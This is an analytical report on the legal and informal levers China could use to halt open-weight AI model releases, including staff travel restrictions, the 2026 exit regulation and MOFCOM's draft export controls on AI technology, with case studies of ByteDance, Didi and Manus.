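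By contrast, the chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao Daily said his wife and children could still travel, and that his children could apply to study abroad as normal. Both accounts can be true if officials are extending the restrictions to families one by one. Beijing had not publicly confirmed any details by 1 October, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026).

The evidence is therefore weaker for the family rule than for the staff rule, and for both it comes mostly from anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation.

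### The rules of September 2026

The exit and entry regulation is much easier to verify because the government published it. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree, and it took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of the regulation's 19 articles cover matters unrelated to AI, such as safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and agencies that help people apply for travel documents.

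The third paragraph of Article 4 is the one that matters to AI companies. It lets MOFCOM and other departments of the State Council, China's central government, stop certain Chinese citizens from leaving the country. It applies to those who break rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or "other regulations", in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", in the translation from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The departments don't need a court order, and immigration officers carry out their decisions.

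Xinhua's Chinese text of the regulation leaves several things open:

- **Proof of a breach.** A ban for passport fraud can follow only after the person has received a penalty of administrative detention. The paragraph on technology mentions no earlier penalty or ruling, so a ministry could perhaps decide that someone has broken the rules and ban them at the same time.
- **Length.** Bans for passport fraud, or for crimes abroad that harm national security, last between six months and three years. The regulation sets no limit for technology cases.
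- **Notice.** The authority must normally tell the person in writing why it has banned them and how they can challenge the decision. It can skip this if telling them might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ministry could easily claim that exception in a case about sensitive technology, and the person might find out at the airport.

Lawyers and analysts also disagree about how far the power extends. Song and Guan say it requires an actual breach, and that a ministry can't ban someone just because of their job or employer. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC (2026) instead reads Article 4 as a clear basis for bans on people who may endanger national security, even if they have not broken a specific export law.

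Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better, since the paragraph starts from a breach of regulations. But the disagreement matters less than it seems, because the main exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens leaving China on national security grounds. Before the new regulation, the authorities reportedly barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving while investigating the company's sale to Meta.

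Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, expects the scope of the rules to become clear only once officials apply them. He told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

The regulation probably isn't the basis for the approval system at Alibaba and DeepSeek. That system began months earlier, and Song and Guan say the regulation creates no new general requirement to get approval before leaving. The regulation doesn't explain the family rule either, because that rule covers relatives, such as a researcher's teenage daughter, who have not broken any export rules. 吳 says the regulation gives officials a legal basis for the later restrictions, but the regulation's text supports that only for people who have committed a breach themselves.

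### What travel control adds to a halt

A travel ban does not stop DeepSeek from releasing model weights, because its engineers can upload them to Hugging Face from Hangzhou. The company released V4.1 Flash 1017 openly in October, almost five months after Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek's top staff needed permission to travel.

Travel control would help Beijing mostly by making people less willing to defy an order. A refused trip hurts the person who makes the decision, while a delayed listing or a lost contract hurts the company. Liang Wenfeng might accept a fine for DeepSeek, but if officials applied the family rule to him, he would probably find it harder to accept that his relatives could not go abroad. Officials could also refuse a trip without mentioning an AI model.

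The travel approval system would suit an informal halt better than the September regulation would. A founder who ignores an official's request by phone has not obviously broken an export rule, so a formal exit ban under Article 4 would be hard to justify. A ban would be easier to justify if Beijing used written export rules, such as October's registration requirement, which covers 23 AI technologies according to Xinhua. If officials treated publishing weights as exporting one of these technologies, a founder who did not register could personally face an exit ban.

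Travel control also makes it harder for a company to escape a halt by moving abroad. Without it, a founder who expected a halt could set up in Singapore and publish from there. Moving the weights would be easy, but the founder would also need the people who know how to train the next model, and officials can refuse to let them leave. New outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July, also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in connection with banned exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Song and Guan advise companies to do legal checks before relocating a core team.

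Travel controls matter more for a permanent halt to open releases than for a short one. Nobody would move to Singapore because officials asked DeepSeek to hold back one model for three months, but a permanent ban on all open releases might make some founders want to leave. Many of the most important ones would already need permission to do so.

A founder whom officials have not yet put on the list can still leave before the start-up becomes important. The exit bans in Article 4 apply only to Chinese citizens and can't bring back anyone already abroad. The head of Qwen's coding models, for example, left for Meta months before the regulation existed.

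Beijing has some hold over people who have left China if they want to visit home. Another paragraph of Article 4 covers citizens who break the law abroad in ways that endanger national security and interests. Once they return, officials can stop them from leaving again for six months to three years. A researcher who took an unpublished model to California and released it there might fall under this paragraph and be barred from leaving China after visiting their parents.

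### Leaks and other uses

The stated purpose of the travel restrictions is to stop sensitive technology and knowledge from leaving China. The companies give away their models' weights, but the weights don't reveal everything about how a model was made. A foreign competitor could learn a lot more by hiring an engineer who knows how the company chose its training data, which experiments failed and how it got unreliable chips to work together.

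The restrictions fit quite well with the goal of preventing leaks of know-how. They cover chip executives, who have no model weights to publish, and officials choose people partly by how important their work is. Officials also did not stop open releases at DeepSeek or Alibaba when they introduced the approval requirement. Asia Times (2026) likewise interpreted the September regulation as an attempt to keep experienced engineers from leaking know-how. Dylan Loh, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told AFP that the regulation signals that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas.

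Critics worry more about the discretion it gives officials. Chong warned that they could stop a wide and "potentially arbitrary" range of people from leaving. 吳 made a similar complaint about the approval system, which has no public standard for who belongs on the list. Some outsiders also suspect that officials want to control relatives so that whole families can't flee together.

The restrictions were probably designed to prevent leaks and poaching, but officials could use them in a dispute over open releases with little change. They already have a list of people who need permission to travel, and they can refuse a request without a public hearing or a published decision. There is no public evidence that they have used a travel request to influence a release, but such a case would be hard to detect because both the official and the executive would have little reason to talk about it.

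### The cost to recruitment

Travel restrictions could also weaken the companies that Beijing wants to protect. Bloomberg warned that the restrictions might make it harder for Chinese AI firms to hire and keep staff, because engineers who want an international career may have to choose early between staying and leaving. Talented young engineers have a reason to go abroad before officials decide that they are important, so the restrictions would keep today's leading researchers in China while pushing out some of their successors.

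Chinese researchers working abroad face a similar choice about coming home. A job at DeepSeek might mean asking permission to attend a conference, and perhaps for a spouse to visit family overseas. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, as Nusca reported. Chinese companies can offer money and the chance to work on leading models, so the effect may be small. So far the warnings are predictions, with no figures on how many people have left early or turned down jobs.

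Researchers who can't easily travel can still build an international reputation by releasing open models that people around the world use. If Beijing also halted open releases, working at a Chinese lab would probably become even less attractive to the researchers with the most choice about where to work.

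## Legal power to block a release

A formal exit ban requires someone to have broken a rule, and until October 2026 it was hard to name a rule that a company would break by posting model weights online. China's AI regulations mostly concern services offered to the Chinese public. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, is now using export law to fill this gap. Companies must already register before they export any AI technology on a published list, and a draft of the export catalogue would treat the first release of a top model as an export that needs a licence. MOFCOM has promised to grant that licence automatically for open releases, but the requirement would still give it legal power over them.

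### The 2023 rules for AI services

The main domestic rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the CAC. If a provider refuses to fix a breach, regulators can suspend the service.

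Article 2 of the measures excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. DeepSeek is a provider when it runs V4 in its chatbot app. Uploading V4's weights to Hugging Face falls largely outside the measures, because the weights generate nothing until someone runs them. A Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on those weights has to comply.

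The CAC does have indirect leverage over developers. Under a technical standard of February 2024, companies building a public service on someone else's model were to use one already filed with the authorities. A developer that fell out with the CAC might therefore lose Chinese businesses as users of its open models. Foreigners could still download them, so this would be a poor way to keep a model in China.

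The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection, and that China's AI legislation helps the industry by spreading information and coordinating the people involved. A strong power to block releases would be surprising in rules that light.

No broader AI law has filled the gap. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but it sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft.

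### From the roundtable to the export catalogue

Export law fits the problem better because it deals with technology leaving China, whoever uses it afterwards. MOFCOM divides technologies into three classes, according to a statement it made during an earlier revision, translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for the rest. MOFCOM can move a technology out of this last class by adding it to the export catalogue, as it did in 2020, complicating the sale of TikTok.

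The legal experts who proposed three levels of control in May 2026 started from open-source software instead of exports. Officials began preparing the government's new catalogue in the first half of the same year, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the discussions, told the account that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI entries since an initial draft several months earlier, and had taken up many of the companies' concerns.

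The MOFCOM-led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July were therefore probably part of the consultation on this draft. Officials raised some measures there that were much harsher than those they published. One unnamed source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models, which is close to what MOFCOM proposed in October.

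Either the companies won concessions over the summer, or some of the ideas were never meant for the catalogue. Yuyuan Tantian was trying to calm foreign fears of an "AI ban", so it had a reason to make the consultation look generous. But the October draft is verifiably milder than the scholars' proposal in at least one respect, because MOFCOM has offered automatic licences where the scholars wanted a security review before the release of advanced open technology.

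### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It also orders that, from that day, exporters register before exporting any of the 40.

The catalogue changes have no legal force yet. The public could comment until 15 November, and there is no sign that the ministries had published a final version by early December. Such a wait would not be unusual, since they proposed the previous revision, which covered battery and gallium technology, in January 2025 and finished it that July.

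The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register in four situations:

1. They transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. They license technology from China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or ultimate controller becomes a foreign entity.
4. MOFCOM tells them to register, by a notice or similar means.

The duty also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the same day that each exporter must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. Exporters therefore already have to check the draft list, although the licences and bans do not yet apply.

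### What the draft would control

Of the 40 technologies, the ministries propose to prohibit the export of 14 and restrict 26. The entries that bear most on AI companies are these:

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and used to provide services | Models trained on "important data" and used to provide services; core technology of the most advanced models |
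| AI agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of performance |
| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Hardware | None reported | Design of AI chips; fast connections between chips in large clusters |

China's Data Security Law distinguishes "core data", which concerns matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy, from "important data", a wider and less sensitive category. Yuyuan Tantian explains that a model trained on either kind is subject to control, however small it is. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described "core large models" as prohibited and "important large models" as restricted. "Core" and "important"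 describe the training data here, so a world-leading model trained on ordinary data would only be restricted. The researcher's wording makes it sound as if Beijing were banning exports of its best models.

For the core technology of large models, the draft has three tests, and meeting any one is enough. The magazine South Reviews gives them in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026):

- Training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
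- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities are at a world-leading level, meaning the global top ten.

One of the agent entries covers planning technology that can break a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. Technology for coordinating 60 or more agents at once, or for using at least 200 outside tools, can also qualify. Many open models are now trained for agent work, so a company might have to check these entries even for a model well under the size limit.

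The draft still lets foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or subscription software, because the technology stays on the company's servers. MOFCOM also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

### The three tests applied to DeepSeek-V3

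DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, long before the announcement, and published enough detail to run the numbers. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token, a word or piece of a word. Its main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to correct the weights. The total is therefore about

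6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

V3's estimated training compute is a thirtieth of the limit of 10^26 operations. To reach the limit with the same design, DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion tokens of training text. The estimate leaves out later stages of training, which were small for V3 but can be much larger for recent reasoning models. V3 also had 671 billion parameters, a third of the 2 trillion limit.

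Soon after its release, V3 was among the top ten models on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. If the October tests had applied at the time, an unreleased model as good as V3 could have been restricted under the ranking test alone, despite using little computing power.

Chinese companies have become good at getting strong results from limited hardware. Most of their large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so they can exceed 2 trillion parameters while staying far below 10^26 operations. The computing test may therefore be the least important of the three for open models. The parameter test already affects several flagships, and the ranking test could affect a much smaller model if it performs very well.

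Ranking is also the hardest test to apply. A model that nobody outside the company has used is not on any public leaderboard, so someone has to estimate its rank. Leaderboards disagree, and one developer may have several versions near the top. It is also unclear whether a model that drops to eleventh place stops being restricted. If it does, a company could avoid the licence by waiting a few months for competitors to overtake it, and officials could in effect delay a release without banning it.

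The test is somewhat easier to use when a company sells a model first and publishes its weights later. By the time the company is ready to upload them, thousands of customers and testers have tried the model through its API, and MOFCOM can look up the model's position.

South Reviews applied the tests to four models. It put Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below the line at 1.6 trillion but in the global top ten. The table adds two newer flagships:

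| Model | Parameters | Weights | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Public | Meets the ranking test, but exempt because already public |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Public | Meets the size test, but exempt because already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Restricted, though foreigners could still use the API |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Closed | Restricted, though foreigners could still use the API |
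| MiniMax M4 | About 3 trillion | Promised | Restricted; an open release would get an automatic licence |

### Whether a first upload is an export

The draft exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means. This covers the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, but does not clearly cover a model that its developer only plans to publish. On a strict reading, the first upload takes the technology out of China while it is still private, so only later downloads are exempt.

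A company could argue that an upload is not an export. China's regulation on technology trade defines an export as moving technology abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a developer who gives away a file has no buyer, price or negotiated contract. MOFCOM has also said that the controls exclude products made with a listed technology. Weights could count as a product of the training method, just as a solar panel is a product of the factory process. The form that exporters fill in is also better suited to ordinary deals. They have to name the recipient, the destination country and the expected value, but an upload to Hugging Face is free and has no single recipient or destination.

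But MOFCOM's own answers strongly suggest that open releases are technology exports. Its spokesperson included "open-sourcing" AI technology in a list of technology exports that would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences. Open releases would not need a licence, even an automatic one, if they were not exports. MOFCOM also counts installing a restricted model on foreign servers as an export, which would make little sense if the weights were merely a product. And an open licence that lets anyone in the world use a model fits the second registration situation, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad.

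财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft, that models already released openly are outside the rules and future open releases can get automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, also treats simplified licences and the exemption for public technology as separate provisions. Xinhua's English article, *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), mentions the exemption for AI already in the public domain but not the automatic licences for new open releases, so someone who read only that article could easily conclude that open source was entirely exempt.

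The first upload of a listed technology is best read as an export. The developer has to register it now and will need a licence once the catalogue takes effect, unless the final text changes this. Developers can still freely export a model that meets none of the tests.

In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, also using a threshold of 10^26 operations. The proposal did not cover openly published weights, and the US government dropped the whole framework in May 2025. MOFCOM's controls do include open releases, so although the ministry has made these easy, it can later make them difficult.

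Updates are harder to classify. Moonshot could argue that most of the technology in Kimi K3.1 Pro had entered the public domain with K3, and MOFCOM could respond that every new set of weights is a new technology. How updates are classified affects many releases, since companies publish upgrades far more often than entirely new models.

The draft also makes it easier to give a model away than to sell it privately. If MiniMax installed a restricted model on a foreign bank's own servers, it would probably need an ordinary licence. If it published the same weights openly, it could get an automatic licence, and the bank could then download them. This makes sense as support for open source, but it is odd in a policy meant to track where sensitive technology goes.

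### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "completed" open-source release and licensing for use abroad. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeated the news that night. The reports did not identify the models DeepSeek had registered. DeepSeek's releases that month included V4.1 Flash 1017 and, on the 20th, an open release of its inference framework, the software that runs its models for users.

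The evidence for MiniMax is better because it comes from a filing to the Hong Kong exchange, and a listed company can get into serious trouble for a false statement of this kind. According to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), MiniMax said in the filing that it had completed the registration required for the open release and overseas licensing of several models, some already out and others still to come. The weights of M3.1 Flash came out on 23 October, the day 第一财经 reported the filing.

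M3.1 Flash is far below the size limit. MiniMax may have registered it because of its ranking or its agent abilities, or to be safe. A company that has to judge its own obligations has good reason to register more than it needs to, since filing an extra form takes little effort and could avoid a penalty. The "expected" models may also have included the much larger M4, which MiniMax launched six weeks later, but M4 does not appear in the filing as reported.

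The two registrations are good evidence that companies treat an open release as something to register. They also show that registration can be much faster than the ordinary licence procedure. The announcement came out on a Friday afternoon, and both companies had finished by the following Thursday. Under the ordinary procedure, MOFCOM has 30 working days to decide whether a technology may be exported and another 15 to examine the signed contract.

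The two registrations are weaker evidence of how MOFCOM will treat other firms. DeepSeek and MiniMax are two of China's best-known AI companies, and officials had good reason to process their forms promptly in a week when foreign users were worried about a ban. An unknown start-up might wait longer. The founder of a young company selling to businesses abroad told 财联社, in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), that smaller firms had previously held back because they had to judge for themselves what was compliant. He expected the two registrations to be a model for others. But firms still have to judge for themselves whether the list covers them, and the Dacheng lawyers were waiting for clearer instructions.

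Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights was subject to the same duty. If the upgrade is as large as K3, it exceeded the 2 trillion limit. There is no public report that Moonshot registered, but it had no duty to announce a registration, unlike a listed company whose investors were anxious about the new rules.

### Registration and approval

The Chinese reports on DeepSeek and MiniMax use the word 登记, "registration". *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by ChinaTechNews, uses "registration" in its opening line but later calls the same event China's "new approval". The two words imply very different powers. A company that only has to register can go ahead once it has given officials the information, whereas one that needs approval has to wait for officials to agree, and they can refuse.

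Announcement No. 48 requires exporters to submit information before they export, but sets out no review, waiting period or grounds for refusal. It therefore falls short of the first form of halt, approval before each release, which Beijing would already be using if MOFCOM had approved the releases. MOFCOM says the purpose is to learn about demand for technology exports, improve its management and guard against risks.

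Existing law treats registration similarly. A contract to export a freely exportable technology takes effect without waiting for registration, whereas a contract to export a restricted one takes effect only when MOFCOM issues the licence. The October duty is a little stricter than ordinary contract registration, because the company must register before exporting the technology.

Still, Chinese officials can turn a notification into an approval without changing its name. Under the 2023 measures, companies "file" their chatbots with the CAC, but in practice regulators test the model and may ask for changes, and the company can't launch until they accept the filing. MOFCOM could do something similar by returning a registration form with questions or leaving it unprocessed. The speed of the October registrations suggests that it wasn't doing this to DeepSeek or MiniMax. A rejected or stalled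 form would be much better evidence of an approval system, but the company might not publicise it.

Even mere registration helps officials who want to intervene, because they learn which models a company considers sensitive and plans to release. If the company files the forms early enough, as MiniMax did for models it had not yet released, officials can call it before the weights go online.

For some imported goods, Chinese law uses "automatic licence" to mean a licence that officials must grant when the trader applies properly, mainly so that they can monitor trade. If the catalogue uses the term the same way, MOFCOM could not refuse an ordinary open release. But its spokesperson promised only that exports would "basically" go ahead as soon as companies reported them, which leaves room for exceptions. Companies could not rely on an automatic licence until the final rules stated whether MOFCOM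 can withhold one, and on what grounds.

### Legal routes to a halt

MOFCOM could stop a release quickly without waiting for the new catalogue. The Foreign Trade Law has long let it temporarily restrict or ban the export of a specific technology outside the catalogue, with approval from the State Council. The law's latest revision renumbered its articles, but MOFCOM based the October registration duty on the same part of the law and described the duty as an approved, temporary measure, so the power very probably survives. The Export Control Law of 2020 also allows temporary controls of up to two years on technologies that are not on the regular control list, with high-level approval.

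Both laws are broad enough to cover a powerful AI model if officials say that national security is at stake. A company might dispute whether an upload is an export, but it would be arguing against a ministry that has already put its view in writing. Few Chinese start-ups would want to go to court over this while waiting for a licence or a stock market listing.

Officials could also use the entry on malicious code against a single model. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, so an automatic licence would not help. MOFCOM seems to mean purpose-built hacking systems, since it describes technology that generates and alters malicious code on its own. But a strong general model can also write malicious code, which is why Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for safety tests. Officials could ban such a release by reading the entry broadly, without using the three tests for large models. They could use the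 data entries in a similar way, because companies rarely publish their training data and outsiders could not easily check an official's claim that some of it was sensitive.

The penalties are less well suited to open releases. The regulation on technology trade sets fines at one to five times the illegal income, but a company earns no direct income from a free download. Serious cases can lead to criminal charges, and the September exit rules also put the managers responsible at personal risk. For a company like DeepSeek, the criminal charges and the risk to managers would matter far more than the fine.

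Export law would support some forms of halt much better than others:

- **Approval before each release.** Once the catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM could remove the automatic licence for open releases and apply the ordinary procedure. The registration website and the list of technologies are already in place.
- **A ban above a threshold.** The draft already contains thresholds. The ministries could move the entry for advanced models from "restricted" to "prohibited", or keep it where it is and refuse licences.
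- **Release inside China only.** This is what an export ban produces on paper, because giving a model to Chinese users is not an export.
- **A ban on all open releases.** Export law does not stretch this far. It does not cover releases confined to China, and the draft leaves most small models alone.

Beijing's legal power is therefore strongest over the advanced models that worried officials in the summer, and weakest over the small ones that run on a laptop. To stop a company from sharing even a small model with Chinese developers, Beijing would need a new rule or an informal request.

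## How technology firms answered earlier orders

Beijing gains little from its legal powers if companies can ignore an order or wait it out. No AI company is publicly known to have been ordered to keep a model's weights private, so the best evidence of how one would react comes from disputes involving TikTok's owner ByteDance, the ride-hailing company Didi and the AI start-up Manus. All three ended up within the limits officials had set, but Didi and Manus had already done what officials objected to.

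### Ways to comply

A company can comply with an order at once, or late, after ignoring an earlier request. It can also bargain, by asking for different terms or changing its plans so that the order does it less harm. Or it can evade the order by following the wording but getting the forbidden result another way, for instance through an affiliate abroad. Many companies do more than one of these in the same dispute.

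A company's compliance, however fast, is evidence of obedience only if the company could have refused and had something to gain by refusing. When the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing in 2020, Ant had no decision to make.

| Company | Main order | Who gave it, and under which rules | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, August 2020 | Get a licence before exporting TikTok's algorithm | MOFCOM and the science ministry; the export catalogue | Promised to comply in two days, applied in 27 | Small, since it wanted to keep the algorithm |
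| Didi, July 2021 | Stop signing up users; app stores to remove the app | CAC; cybersecurity and data rules | Days | 18 months without new users, its New York listing and an 8 billion yuan fine |
| Meta and Manus, April 2026 | Undo a completed sale | NDRC; foreign investment security review | About six weeks to cut ties, 15 to announce Manus's independence | A deal worth about $2 billion |

### TikTok's algorithm

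In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. Two weeks later, on 28 August, the two Chinese ministries added 23 technologies to the restricted part of the export catalogue. The change took effect the same day, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. One new entry covered technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users, as TikTok's algorithm does. ByteDance now needed a licence to sell or license the algorithm to an American buyer.

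The announcement did not name ByteDance. The commerce ministry said it had been consulting on the revision since July 2018, according to Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020), and it had not updated the list since 2008. Some revision was probably coming anyway, but the timing is hard to explain without TikTok. Cui Fan, a trade professor, promptly told Xinhua that ByteDance should consider suspending its sale talks. Within a week, the government had publicly stressed its right to approve or block such sales, according to Bloomberg's *Beijing confirms it has the right to make or break TikTok* (2020).

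Two days after the rules changed, ByteDance said it would "strictly abide" by them, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020). Its general counsel, quoted by TechCentral, said it would follow both American and Chinese law. But it kept negotiating, and by late September it was close to a deal with Oracle and Walmart that it said would not transfer its algorithm or technology (TechNode, 2020). It still applied to Beijing's city commerce bureau for an export licence, which it announced on 24 September, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance applies for tech export licence in China* (2020). ByteDance was therefore asking for permission while designing a deal that needed as little permission as possible.

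No decision on the licence became public, and the licence soon mattered less because American courts blocked Trump's ban and President Biden withdrew it in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok to cut its ties with ByteDance, including over the algorithm. China maintained that its law required the algorithm to stay under Chinese control, according to Fortune (2025), so ByteDance could not satisfy both governments. ByteDance had not sold TikTok by the January 2025 deadline, and the app was unavailable in the United States for several hours.

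The deal that ended the dispute closed in January 2026. American investors hold most of a new joint venture that handles data security and content moderation. Lv reported in *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* (2026) that ByteDance has 19.9%, the largest single stake. TikTok's existing American companies keep the advertising and shopping businesses. Trivium China, in *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), found the structure largely unchanged from the one the two governments had reportedly agreed on the previous September, but could not tell from the announcement who owns the algorithm. A deputy head of the CAC had said in September that the agreement included licensing the algorithm, which suggests that ByteDance still owns it.

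Beijing's export rule gave it a say in the TikTok sale for more than five years. But this is weak evidence that ByteDance would obey an order that hurt it, because ByteDance never wanted to sell its best technology and the rule gave it a good reason to refuse. The final deal looks a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years before, according to Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. An order to stop open releases might also suit Alibaba, which already keeps its flagship model closed for commercial reasons, but Moonshot would have much less to gain.

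### Didi's New York listing

Didi had a lot to lose by obeying. In the weeks before it sold shares in New York, the CAC suggested that it delay the listing and check its data security, according to unnamed people cited by The Wall Street Journal. The regulator did not forbid the listing. Under pressure from its investors, Didi went ahead and raised $4.4 billion on 30 June 2021.

Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and told Didi to stop registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, saying the company had illegally collected personal data. It had 25 more Didi apps removed within a week. Didi said it would comply, but its consent hardly mattered because the app stores carried out the removals. People who already had the app could still use it to order a car.

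In December Didi announced that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange. No agency had published an order to do so, but Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that regulators had asked Didi's executives for a plan. The shares stopped trading there in June 2022, more than 80% below their offering price. That July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6% of its 2021 revenue, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. Didi publicly accepted the decision. It could register new users again from January 2023.

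Didi ignored one informal suggestion and then obeyed every later instruction, apparently including an unpublished request to delist. Shareholders lost far more from the fall in its share price than Didi paid in fines. Later disputes over Nvidia chips showed that companies still resist informal guidance when it would damage their products. But after what happened to Didi, founders are much less likely to treat a regulator's "suggestion" as optional when it comes days before a big release.

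The CAC also made a general rule in response to the case. From February 2022, online platforms with personal data on more than a million users needed a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. If a company ignored a private request and published a model, officials could likewise punish it and then write a rule for everyone else.

### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Engineers in Beijing developed an early version, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for Chambers. In mid-2025 the start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta announced in December that it was buying Butterfly Effect. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that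 Manus would close its Chinese operations, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Manus moved to Singapore before officials gave it any order, so it was not evading one. But the move would have made a sale to an American buyer much easier if Beijing had treated the company as Singaporean.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said on 8 January 2026 that it would check the Manus deal against the country's rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told two Manus executives not to leave China. Some accounts call this an exit ban, but Chambers points out that the newspaper described it as guidance. MOFCOM said it was not aware of the matter.

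On 27 April the NDRC announced that it had prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in a single sentence. The commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls it the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

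The rules for these reviews have been in force since 2021. They cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and officials can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. Companies can't appeal the decision or challenge it in court. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) explains that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, data and key staff come from, so a company that moves its headquarters may still be within their reach. The NDRC's decision referred to the "Manus project" instead of a company's shares. The Chambers analysis suggests that this wording let officials treat the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter.

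Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks the deal also raised serious export control concerns. The Chambers analysis is more cautious, because MOFCOM only listed the export rules as something to check and never announced a breach. The existing export catalogue's entry on AI interfaces was also narrow, covering only technology designed for Chinese and China's minority languages. That caution seems right, because the investment review is the only power officials are known to have used. Such a review would not help them stop an open release, because nobody gains control of DeepSeek by downloading its weights.

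The companies may have tried to bargain before the order. The review rules let a buyer answer questions, change its plan or accept conditions, and the Chambers analysis infers that a prohibition usually follows failed talks. Neither side has published an account of such talks.

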